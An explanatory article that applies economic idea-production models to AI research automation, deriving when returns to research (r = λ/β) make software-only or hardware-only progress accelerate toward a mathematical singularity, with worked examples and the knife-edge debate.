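# Software-only and hardware-only singularities: when returns to AI research are high enough for progress to accelerate

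## How AI research can feed on itself

A software-only singularity and a hardware-only singularity are two hypothetical courses of AI development. Both begin when AI systems take over the research that improves AI. In the software-only case, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods for a fixed stock of computer chips, and progress keeps accelerating. In the hardware-only case, AI systems design better chips while the algorithms stay the same. "Singularity" is used in the mathematical sense, meaning that some quantity in the model, such as the efficiency of AI software, goes to infinity at a finite date. No real quantity does that, so in practice the word means a period of faster and faster progress that some limit eventually ends.

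Whether a software-only or hardware-only singularity could happen depends on two opposing effects. Each advance adds to the research effort available for the next one, but also tends to make the next one harder to find. Economists have studied the second effect in other industries for decades and have supplied most of the tools used in this field.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback in 1959. He wrote that a good enough machine, which he priced at $100 million, could start "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) quotes the passage, along with Good's guess that the transition from no very good machines to a great many would be very short.

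The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

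Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His argument shows that better machines are better designers, but not how long each round of design takes. To get an explosion, he also needed to assume that improvements do not get harder to find too fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that the explosion may also fail if another necessary input becomes a bottleneck.

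Whether progress accelerates depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose a group of AI researchers does 100 units of research a year, and spends a year finding an improvement that raises its output to 110 units. If the next improvement of the same size takes 105 units of research, the group finds it in about eleven and a half months, and progress is speeding up. If it takes 120 units, the group needs about thirteen months, and progress is slowing down even though the researchers are better than they were.

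The premise is not a safe one to take for granted. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a constant rate of progress has required substantially more research labour over time, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### Two ways to get more researchers

AI improves through software and hardware. Software here means the algorithms, data, code and training methods that determine how much a given amount of computing achieves. Hardware contributes through the quality of chips, meaning how much computation they deliver per dollar or per joule, and through the number of chips.

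Tom Davidson combined these in a 2023 report on the speed of AI "takeoff" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson's measure, effective compute, is a product:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling software efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling the amount of physical computing. If the software of 2025 is ten times as efficient as the software of 2020, one arithmetic operation with the newer software achieves as much as ten with the older.

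The same multiplication applies to the number of automated researchers. Suppose a data centre can run 1,000 AI researchers at once. Software that halves the computation each one needs would let the same machines run 2,000. Chips that deliver twice the computation per dollar would also allow 2,000 on the same budget, once they are installed. Both improvements together would allow 4,000. Other improvements make each AI researcher better instead of increasing their number. Modellers usually account for this by measuring research effort in human-equivalent hours, so one system that does the work of two people counts as two.

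The software route is much faster than the hardware route because a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI systems reached expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. AI systems have not yet reached expert level, but the share of research tasks they perform is rising fast. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

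This kind of feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. But people still did much of the work, and better chips did not increase the number of engineers. Full automation would remove that limit.

### Growth rates, doubling times and elasticities

A growth rate is a proportional change over a period. A quantity that goes from 100 to 110 in a year has grown by 10%. If it keeps growing at 10% a year, it doubles about every seven years. Growth is exponential when the growth rate, and therefore the doubling time, is constant. For example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years, or one every nine months on average.

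Some things have grown faster than exponentially. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the example of human population, which was about 200 million in the year 0. The first doubling took 1,100 years, and the next four took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises as a power of the level reached, and its equation has a singularity, a finite time at which the level becomes infinite. Actual population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

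An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the input doubles the output. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.41, and doubling the output requires four times the input. If the output is a power of the input, the exponent is the elasticity, so the exponents in the next equation are elasticities.

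### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research progress in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI in this form:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of the technology, for instance how much useful research AI software gets out of a given amount of computing.
- E is research effort, the total work going into research at a given time, whether people or AI systems do it.
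- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to research effort. It falls below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work or cannot split a problem into parallel parts.
- β (beta) expresses how fast improvements get harder to find as the technology advances. At β = 0 they get no harder, and the higher β is, the faster the difficulty rises.

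*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and its economic effects, uses the same form for chips and offers convenient numbers. With λ = 0.5, a doubling of investment in hardware research raises the growth rate of hardware efficiency by a factor of √2. With a β of 0.5, a doubling of the efficiency already reached lowers that growth rate by the same factor. (The notation varies between papers. *GATE* writes φ for what is β here, while others use φ for 1 − β.)

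The two exponents matter most as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research. Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 0.25, and a technology is improving by 10% a year. If research effort doubles and stays at its new level, growth jumps to about 14%. Further improvements get harder to find as the technology advances, so growth falls to about 12% by the time A has doubled and to 10% after A doubles again. One doubling of effort therefore allowed two doublings of technology before growth returned to its old rate, which matches λ/β = 2.

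There is another way to read the same ratio. For the growth rate to stay constant, rising effort has to offset rising difficulty exactly, which requires

λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

This means A grows r times as fast as E. In the example, effort has to grow by 5% a year to keep the technology growing by 10%. So on a steady growth path, r is the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. Davidson's report gives its estimates in nearly this form, as doublings of software or of hardware efficiency per doubling of cumulative research spending.

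This reading also suggests how to measure r. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional approach compares past growth in the quality of algorithms with past growth in the research inputs behind it. If quality grew faster, r is above one. Both growth rates are hard to measure, and some published estimates of r for software are above one while others are below.

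The constant θ affects the overall pace, but r determines whether a fully automated research loop speeds up or slows down.

### When one input holds back another

The Jones equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research combines several inputs, including the thinking that goes into an experiment and the computing power it uses. More of one may or may not make up for a shortage of the other. If it doesn't, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck of the kind Cunningham and colleagues mention.

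Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a cost-minimising producer uses when their relative price changes by 1%. Left and right shoes cannot replace each other, so their elasticity is zero. Someone with ten left shoes and one right shoe has one pair, and a hundred more left shoes would not help. Taxis and the London Underground, an example from Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, are close substitutes, so their elasticity is high. If taxis get cheaper, people switch to them from the Underground.

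An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line between these extremes. The table shows how research output changes when research labour grows but computing does not. It uses economists' standard formula, with equal weight on the two inputs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with the original labour | With 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
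| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output can never exceed 2, even with unlimited labour. Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling of this kind, set by the scarcer input, but there is no ceiling at 1 or above. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this distinction to computing and research labour in AI, where the conclusion about a software-only explosion depends heavily on whether the elasticity is below 1.

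The same reasoning covers tasks that AI systems cannot yet do. Davidson's report gives a simplified example about the whole economy, in which AI automates half of all tasks. People move to the other half, which doubles output. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half could then raise output by at most another factor of four, based on Davidson's best guess about how well more output on some tasks can substitute for less on others. Davidson applies the same logic to research.

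### What each singularity holds fixed

As long as people do the research, effort depends mainly on how many of them employers hire. Full automation ties effort to the technology itself. In the software-only case the stock of computing, c, is constant, and A is the efficiency of AI software, so that

E = c · A

Doubling A now doubles E, and that doubling of effort can support r further doublings of A. Each doubling of A can therefore lead to more than one further doubling when r is above one, but less than one when r is below one.

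Shah and colleagues credit the term "software-only singularity" to Davidson, whose 2023 report introduced it, and the shorter "software singularity" to Epoch AI. *The AI explosion might never happen*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes Davidson's description of the loop, in which better software yields more effective computing, which allows more software research, which yields better software. Above a certain threshold, the level of software in theory goes to infinity in finite time, even if the amount of physical computing stays fixed. Davidson thought this more likely than not once AI could do all cognitive work, but allowed that costly experiments or long training runs might prevent it.

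Unlike Davidson's term for the software case, "hardware-only singularity" can't be credited to a particular source. In this case, software stays constant, A is the quality of chips, and AI systems do the research that improves them. Better chips deliver more computation per dollar, so the same budget runs more automated researchers, who then design better chips. Hardware has its own λ and β, and so its own r, which may differ greatly from the value for software.

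The older phrase "intelligence explosion" is less precise. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues apply it to any dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

The software-only and hardware-only cases are not forecasts, since companies work on software and chips at the same time. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field of research feeds the others and how higher economic output pays for more research. The software-only and hardware-only cases leave out both effects, which makes it harder for progress to accelerate in them.

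## What happens above and below the threshold

When AI systems do all the research on AI software, research effort equals the stock of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, E = c · A. Substituting this into the idea production function gives an equation in which only A changes. The equation has an exact solution, so we can use algebra to work out how the model behaves on each side of r = 1. It is harder to establish whether real AI research behaves like the model.

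### Deriving the condition

The idea production function sets the growth rate of A equal to θ · E^λ · A^(−β). Replacing E with c · A gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The stock of computing is constant, so θ · c^λ is constant too, and the growth rate changes only when A changes. When A rises by 1%, the extra research effort raises the growth rate by about λ percent, and the greater difficulty of further improvements lowers it by about β percent. The net change is about λ − β percent, which is why the exponent is λ − β.

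If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. Since A keeps rising, progress accelerates. If β is larger, the growth rate falls and progress slows down. Dividing both sides of λ > β by β gives λ/β > 1, which is the condition r > 1.

Modellers often write the same equation in terms of the amount added to A per unit of time, which is the growth rate multiplied by A:

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

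An exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary compound growth. Any exponent above 1 gives hyperbolic growth.

Forethought illustrates the condition with round numbers. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output is reinvested as new input. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. Now suppose input has doubled to 400 units. If output has also doubled, to 40, reinvestment adds 4 units and growth stays at 1%. If output has instead quadrupled to 80, reinvestment adds 8 units and growth rises to 2%. If input then doubles again to 800 and output quadruples again to 320, growth rises to 4%.

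The condition does not depend on θ or c. With λ = 0.6, a developer with ten times as many chips makes progress about four times as fast, but the extra chips don't affect whether its progress accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a somewhat more general model, in which more computing, money or researchers can speed up progress without moving the system across the threshold.

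### Solving the equation

Let s stand for λ − β, and let g be the growth rate at the start, when A equals A0. At any later level the growth rate is g · (A/A0)^s, and integrating gives

A(t) = A0 · (1 − s·g·t)^(−1/s)

The growth rate at time t is g / (1 − s·g·t).

The growth rate g is continuously compounded, so A would double every year if g stayed constant at 0.69 a year. Time is measured from the point when automation is complete, so g already includes any jump in research effort from AI systems taking over.

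When s is positive, the expression in brackets starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero. A becomes infinite when the expression reaches zero, at

t = 1/(s·g)

The date of the singularity depends on s, which equals λ · (1 − 1/r), and on the initial growth rate g. With r = 1.2 and g = 0.69, the singularity comes after about 29 years if λ is 0.3, 14 years if λ is 0.6, and 9 years if λ is 1. Estimating the date therefore requires estimates of λ and g as well as r.

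When s is negative, the expression in brackets grows, and A eventually grows roughly as a power of time, t^(1/(β−λ)). Its growth rate falls but never reaches zero, and A has no ceiling. The slowdown can be very mild. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord tabulates how A grows under different exponents in the equation for dA/dt. With an exponent of 0.5, A grows as the square of time. With 0.999, it grows as the thousandth power of time, which would look exponential for a very long time.

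"Slowing" here means that the growth rate falls. The amount added to A each year still increases as long as β is less than 1 + λ.

At s = 0, the case of exact balance, the growth rate stays at g and A grows exponentially, and the formula does not apply.

### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6 and software efficiency is initially growing at 0.69 a year. The table compares three values of r, obtained by changing only β.

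| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| s = λ − β | −0.15 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gain in A after 1 year | 1.93 times | 2 times | 2.05 times |
| After 5 years | 16 times | 32 times | 70 times |
| After 10 years | 116 times | 1,024 times | 135,000 times |
| Time taken by the tenth doubling | 2.7 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Singularity | none | none | after 14.4 years |

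After ten years the highest and lowest cases differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but after one year they differ by only about 6%. That is far less than the uncertainty in current measurements. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of recent annual progress across all AI software that include both 3.5 times and 10 times. An observer who knew only the first year's progress could not tell which case applied. Burtsev likewise finds that a system that has just crossed the threshold may at first be hard to distinguish from one accelerating for ordinary reasons, such as rising investment.

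In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(−s) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes 11.6 months, and each later one takes about 93% as long as its predecessor. The first ten doublings take 7.2 years, the next ten 3.6 years and the ten after that 1.8 years. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into 14.4 years.

With r = 0.8, the first doubling takes 12.6 months and each later one takes 11% longer than the one before. Ten doublings take almost 18 years, and infinitely many could not happen in a finite time.

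### Accelerating progress and fast progress

Progress can stay slow for a long time even when r is above the threshold. If r were 1.02 in the example, progress would accelerate from the start, but the singularity would be about 123 years away. With r = 1.2 and an initial growth rate of 2% a year, it would be 500 years away. Human population growth likewise stayed slow for most of the centuries in which it was accelerating.

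Below the threshold, progress can still be very fast for a time. Automation may suddenly increase research effort, because a developer can run many more AI researchers than it ever had human ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress would then be much faster than today, whether or not it went on to accelerate.

Suppose r is 0.8, λ is 0.6, and automation multiplies research effort by ten. The growth rate of A jumps by a factor of four, from 0.69 to 2.76 a year, and then falls steadily. Even so, A rises tenfold in the first year and about 1,800-fold in five years. It stays ahead of the case where r is 1.2 and there is no jump for more than nine years.

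If effort jumps by a factor F, growth returns to its old rate once A has risen by a factor of F^(r/(1−r)). For a tenfold jump, that takes a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency at r = 0.8, but only a tenfold gain at r = 0.5. Calling every value of r below the threshold of one a "fizzle" hides this difference.

Ord points out that if automation simply made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion would then be present even though the shape of the progress curve had not changed, so finding that r is below one would be weak grounds for reassurance.

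### Other ways of writing the threshold

Several papers state the condition in different terms. Cunningham and colleagues use the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A, which is the percentage change in annual progress when A rises by 1%. They describe growth as "fizzling out" when this elasticity is below one and as a self-sustaining acceleration when it is above one.

Two feedback loops contribute to software progress. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones with research effort fixed, which contributes 1 − β in the Jones equation. The second is the extra research effort that better software provides, which adds λ. The sum 1 − β + λ exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β. In the example with r = 1.2, the direct loop contributes 0.5 and the research loop 0.6, so together they exceed one, at 1.1, though neither does alone.

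Burtsev instead defines a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the number epidemiologists use for the new infections each case causes. It is

feedback gain / hardening rate

The feedback gain measures how much a small improvement in AI capability raises the productivity of later research. The hardening rate measures how much the same improvement reduces productivity by using up the easier discoveries. If capability is the logarithm of A, the feedback gain is λ and the hardening rate is β, so the reproduction number is r.

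Burtsev's version, unlike the Jones equation, explicitly accounts for the potential feedback gain lost in testing an idea, training a new system with it and putting that system to work. If the potential gain is 0.6 and the hardening rate is 0.5, the reproduction number is 1.2 when nothing is lost, but 0.96 when a fifth of the gain is lost. Slow or unreliable testing could therefore put a system below the threshold even if its AI researchers were very good.

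The same framework covers several developers who learn from each other. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1. Progress in the field can then accelerate even though neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone. An estimate of r for one company may therefore understate r for the industry.

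Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, whereas elsewhere in this literature r usually means λ/β. Both have a threshold of one, so a statement that r is above one means the same thing in either notation, but the values differ. With λ = 0.6, an r of 1.2 in the usual sense is 1.1 in Ord's, and an r of 0.8 is 0.85. Burtsev uses r for the baseline productivity of research, which does not affect the threshold.

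### What the model assumes

The derivation assumes full automation, research effort proportional to A, constant exponents and a fixed amount of computing power. Changing any of these assumptions can move the threshold or remove it.

Full automation lets research effort grow as fast as A. If people still do part of the work and their number is constant, research effort grows more slowly. For example, suppose AI and human labour have equal weight in research and an elasticity of substitution of 1. Doubling A then raises research effort by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. With an elasticity below 1, the fixed supply of human labour caps research effort, so no value of r can sustain an acceleration while improvements keep getting harder to find.

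The second premise, that effort is proportional to A, holds only if A measures research done per unit of computing. Much of the available data measures other things, such as the computation needed to train an image classifier or the number of examples a system needs to learn from. Epoch AI cautions that r = 1 does not always mean much for such measures.

Even with the right measure, assuming that research effort grows in proportion to A may be too pessimistic, because it leaves out gains in the researchers' ability. Ord calls what the model describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards the model as something of a lower bound because of this omission. If research effort grew as A^1.5, for example, progress would accelerate whenever r exceeded two thirds.

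If λ and β never change, a system that starts above the threshold stays above it until the singularity, but there is little reason to expect them to stay constant in real research. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminated all the computing that process uses, overall efficiency would only double. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

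Burtsev models the same possibility with a hardening rate that rises as a research paradigm approaches its limit. The acceleration ends when the reproduction number falls below one, which happens before the paradigm reaches that limit. A major scientific advance could extend the limit and start another acceleration.

The threshold is best read as a test of whether progress is speeding up at a particular level of technology. Extrapolating to a singularity date assumes that returns to research stay the same at every later level.

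The effect of assuming fixed computing is less clear, because the assumption could either understate or overstate software progress. It could understate progress because the stock of chips is actually growing. Steady growth in computing would keep software progress from dying out even below the threshold. Software growth would settle at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of computing, or four times that rate for r = 0.8.

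If AI also raises economic output, and output pays for more research, the threshold is lower. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a simple model of a whole economy in which research effort depends on the stock of capital. Growth is hyperbolic if r plus the elasticity of output with respect to capital exceeds one, and polynomial (a power of time) if the sum is below one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply this condition to an estimate of 0.32 for r in the US economy as a whole. Growth would then be hyperbolic if the elasticity were above 0.68, which they consider plausible once AI can replace human labour.

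The equation leaves out the computing that experiments use. Epoch AI notes that if experiments need a lot of computation, and better software does little to reduce that need, the model overstates the case for a software-only singularity. This omission is a more serious problem than the others because the stock of computing is, by definition, fixed in the software-only case.

### What the infinity means

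Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects A to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation will stop describing reality before the singularity, because efficiency approaches a ceiling or because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Forethought similarly describes accelerating growth as always part of an S-curve, which steepens and then levels off.

A model with a singularity can still be useful if its curve fits far enough before it fails. Biologists use exponential growth to model the early growth of a bacterial colony, even though growth never stops in the model and the real colony will run out of food.

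Suppose software efficiency follows the r = 1.2 curve until it has risen a millionfold, after 10.8 years, and then levels off, well before the modelled singularity at 14.4 years. The prediction of infinite efficiency would be wrong, but a forecast of constant growth would have given a gain of only about 1,800 times by then. Ord observes that a hyperbola may fit for a shorter time than an exponential and still cover as large a range of capabilities, because so much of its growth comes late. If the r = 1.2 curve continued without levelling off, efficiency would rise from 135,000 times its starting level in year 10 to about 2 quadrillion times in year 14, five months before the singularity. There is less reason to trust the curve as it approaches that date.

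Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model leaves something out. Likewise, some effect missing from this equation has to take over before the date 1/(s·g), if none has already.

The one exception is that some measures can go to infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite if its reliability on a set of tasks reaches 100%, although the system may still be unable to do anything harder. The efficiency of AI software is not such a measure, because an infinite value of A would mean unlimited research from a finite amount of computing.

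## The case of exact balance

When r is exactly 1, λ equals β. Each doubling of software efficiency then adds just enough research effort to produce the next doubling in the same time. The exponent λ − β is zero, so A drops out of the right-hand side of the growth equation:

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ

With a fixed stock of computing, c, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.

When r = 1, a one-off increase in computing permanently raises the growth rate of A. If λ is 0.6, doubling a developer's computing once raises that rate by about 52%, whatever the value of r. At r = 0.8, the gain fades, and growth returns to its old rate once A has risen 16-fold. At r = 1.2, growth would accelerate anyway, and the doubling brings the singularity in the earlier example forward from 14.4 years to 9.5.

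### When computing grows too

Now let computing grow at a constant rate n, so that c = c0 · e^(nt). If g is the growth rate of A at the start, its growth rate at time t is

g · e^(λnt)

The growth rate itself now grows exponentially, at the rate λn. Integrating gives

A(t) = A0 · exp[(g/λn) · (e^(λnt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but A is finite at every date, so there is no singularity.

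If λ is 0.6, A initially grows at 0.69 a year (a doubling every year), and computing doubles every two years, then the growth rate of A doubles every 3.3 years. Software efficiency rises about 440-fold in five years and 14-billion-fold in ten, compared with 32-fold and 1,024-fold when computing is fixed. Growth can therefore be extremely fast without a singularity. In this example, software efficiency stays higher than it would with r = 1.2 and fixed computing until less than two weeks before the singularity in that case.

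Davidson and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a network of technologies that contribute to one another's progress. If the combined feedback exactly offsets diminishing returns and outside inputs keep growing, the technologies grow double-exponentially.

Economic historians have used the same kind of curve. In a 1988 model by Ronald Lee, which Jones sets out in the survey *Growth and Ideas* (2004), more people produce more ideas, and ideas raise incomes, which lets the population grow. The model assumes that ideas get no harder to find, so income per person grows as a double exponential. This roughly resembles the historical record of thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by a steep rise. But the model also predicts that population growth will accelerate without end, and actual population growth has slowed.

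Software progress can accelerate while r is below 1 if computing is also growing, so acceleration alone does not show that r has reached 1. With r = 0.8 in the example above, software growth would double from its starting rate and settle at 1.39 a year, four times the growth rate of computing.

### The knife-edge criticism

Economists call exact balance a "knife-edge" because a small deviation in either direction changes the long-run result. They argued about it well before anyone applied these models to AI.

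The dispute concerned models of economic growth that Paul Romer and others published around 1990. In these models human researchers produce ideas, and the number of new ideas per year is proportional to the number of existing ones:

dA/dt = constant × researchers × A^φ, with φ = 1

Here φ is 1 − β, so φ = 1 means that improvements get no harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, growth is exponential if φ is exactly one, slows gradually toward zero if φ is slightly below one, and explodes if φ is slightly above one. In the AI loop, exponential growth requires 1 + λ − β to equal one.

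Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to φ = 1 mainly on empirical grounds. If φ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. But the number of scientists in rich countries had risen rapidly for decades, and growth had not accelerated. Jones's modified model, the source of the idea production function, lets φ be less than one. Long-run growth then depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and ultimately on population growth.

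Robert Solow had made the theoretical objection a year earlier, about models that need exactly constant returns to capital. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), he called this assumption very nonrobust and wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck".

### Replies to the criticism

Jones criticizes φ = 1 but doesn't think the knife-edge objection is enough to reject a model. Jones points out that every model of sustained exponential growth contains an equation in which some quantity grows in proportion to itself. Older models assumed that technology did so. Economists should therefore ask where such an assumption is most believable.

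Jones proposes a test: hold people's behaviour fixed, double a quantity, and ask whether the amount added each year also doubles. Physical capital fails this test because doubling capital alone much less than doubles output. It is also far from obvious that ten hours of study a week adds twice as much skill to someone already twice as skilled. Jones finds little intuition or evidence that ideas pass the test. Population is the least objectionable case, because twice as many people with the same family sizes have twice as many children.

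AI software does not obviously pass this test. When its efficiency doubles, the annual improvement doubles only if the gain from extra research effort exactly cancels the added difficulty, and nothing in the model makes the two effects equal.

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, argue that exact balance is less special than it looks. Sustained growth requires only that the growth rate approach some positive constant as knowledge accumulates, not that the exponent be exactly one at every level of technology. Returns could be decreasing, increasing or alternating along the way.

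In Dalgaard and Kreiner's example, the growth rate of knowledge depends on the elasticity of substitution between knowledge and research labour. If the elasticity is above one, the growth rate falls towards a positive constant that does not depend on population. If it is below one, the growth rate falls towards that of the population. The Jones equation assumes an elasticity of exactly one, which is also a special case. Dalgaard and Kreiner see little hope of measuring the true value.

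The argument is a good reason not to read too much into one convenient equation, but a weaker reason to think exact balance is likely in AI. Dalgaard and Kreiner set aside explosive growth by assumption, but whether growth explodes is the question in dispute here. Their example with an elasticity above one also implies that knowledge would keep growing exponentially even with no researchers.

Another response is to stop treating exponential growth as the standard. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, argue for a broader idea of regular growth and illustrate it with the Jones model when population is constant. The software-only case below the threshold is similar, with A growing roughly as a power of time.

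Other economists kept the exponent of one and tried to explain why more researchers had not produced faster growth. In their models, a larger economy makes more kinds of products, so research is spread more thinly. Herzer later tested models of this type against models like Jones's and found strong evidence for the latter. This evidence concerns human research across whole economies, so it cannot settle whether λ exceeds β for AI software.

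A long period of steady growth doesn't show that a technology is in exact balance. Jones attributes about 80% of US growth after the Second World War to rising education and a growing share of workers doing research, and only about 20% to population growth in the countries that produce ideas. Those increases happened to be smooth enough to keep growth roughly constant, but they can't continue forever. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, warns that growth at the technological frontier could therefore slow markedly. Steady progress in AI software has likewise depended on rapidly growing inputs, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if those inputs were fixed.

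### Exact balance in models of AI research

Epoch AI mentions exact balance only in a footnote to its 2024 article, as a "knife-edged scenario" that it neglects for simplicity. That is reasonable if r is a single unknown constant, since the chance that it equals exactly one is practically zero. Davidson and colleagues use exact balance in their simulations as the boundary curve between combinations of parameters that produce a singularity and those that don't.

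*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives what happens on the boundary in a model where AI never takes over research completely. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. Each has its own returns to research, and the lower of the two returns determines long-run growth.

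If the lower value is exactly one, the growth rate may change for a while as AI takes over more tasks, but it settles at a positive constant. If efficiency is the bottleneck because it has the lower returns, that constant depends on the stock of computing. If capability is the bottleneck, it depends on the number of human researchers. Tadepalli does not count either outcome as an intelligence explosion, because the growth rate eventually stops rising.

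### Why near-balance matters more

Real values of r are unlikely to equal one, but they could easily be close to it. With fixed computing, the growth rate is proportional to A^s, where s = λ − β. It therefore doubles only once A has risen by a factor of

2^(1/s)

when s is positive, and halves once A has risen by 2^(1/|s|) when s is negative. The table assumes λ = 0.6.

| r | Rise in A before the growth rate halves or doubles | Growth rate after a millionfold rise in A (start = 1) |
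|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | halves after 100 times | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | halves after 33,000 times | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | halves after 2^82 times | 0.84 |
| 1 | never changes | 1 |
| 1.02 | doubles after 2^85 times | 1.18 |
| 1.1 | doubles after 330,000 times | 2.1 |
| 1.2 | doubles after 1,024 times | 4.0 |

At r = 1.02, the growth rate would double only after software efficiency had improved by a factor of 2^85, which is about 4 followed by 25 zeros. No one expects an improvement that large, so the doubling would never happen in practice. Another 700-fold gain, like the one Cunningham and colleagues estimate since GPT-2, would raise the growth rate by about 8% at r = 1.02 and lower it by about 8% at r = 0.98. Current measurements could not detect either change.

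Values of r just above and below 1 also give similar forecasts. If efficiency initially doubles every year, a millionfold gain takes 18.4 years at r = 1.02, 19.9 years at r = 1 and 21.7 years at r = 0.98.

Growth in computing brings the singularity much closer but doesn't make the paths easier to tell apart at first. If computing doubles every two years, the singularity at r = 1.02 comes after about 16 years instead of 123. After five years, the growth rate is 2.1 a year at r = 1.02, 2.0 at r = 1 and 1.8 at r = 0.98. By the date of the singularity, the path at r = 1 has passed 120 doublings, so growth on either path would almost certainly have hit some limit by then.

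An estimate of r just above one should therefore not count as a prediction of runaway growth, nor one just below as a prediction that progress will fizzle out. Tadepalli's simulations give a median of 0.99 for the lower of the two returns and a baseline estimate of 1.07, a difference Tadepalli does not consider meaningful. When r is this close to one, the next decade of progress depends far more on the initial growth rate and the growth of computing than on whether r is above or below one.

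### When r passes through one

The returns to research may also change as software improves. In that case, r could equal one at some point without any luck. If r falls gradually from 1.2 to 0.8, for example, it has to pass through one.

With a fixed amount of computing power, the proportional growth rate rises while r is above one, peaks when r reaches one, and declines as r falls further.

Suppose λ stays at 0.6 while β starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.01 with each doubling of A. Then r starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 after ten doublings, when A has risen about a thousandfold. The growth rate peaks at that point, at 1.41 times its starting value. After another ten doublings, r is 0.86 and the growth rate is back to its starting value. If r had stayed at 1.2, the growth rate after those twenty doublings would have been four times its starting value and still rising.

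Progress would look steady around the peak. In this example, the growth rate stays within 5% of its maximum while A rises about 200-fold, which takes around five and a half years if A was initially doubling every year. An observer might mistake this period for a lasting exponential trend. However, r equals one only for an instant, and growth is already bound to slow unless returns recover or computing grows.

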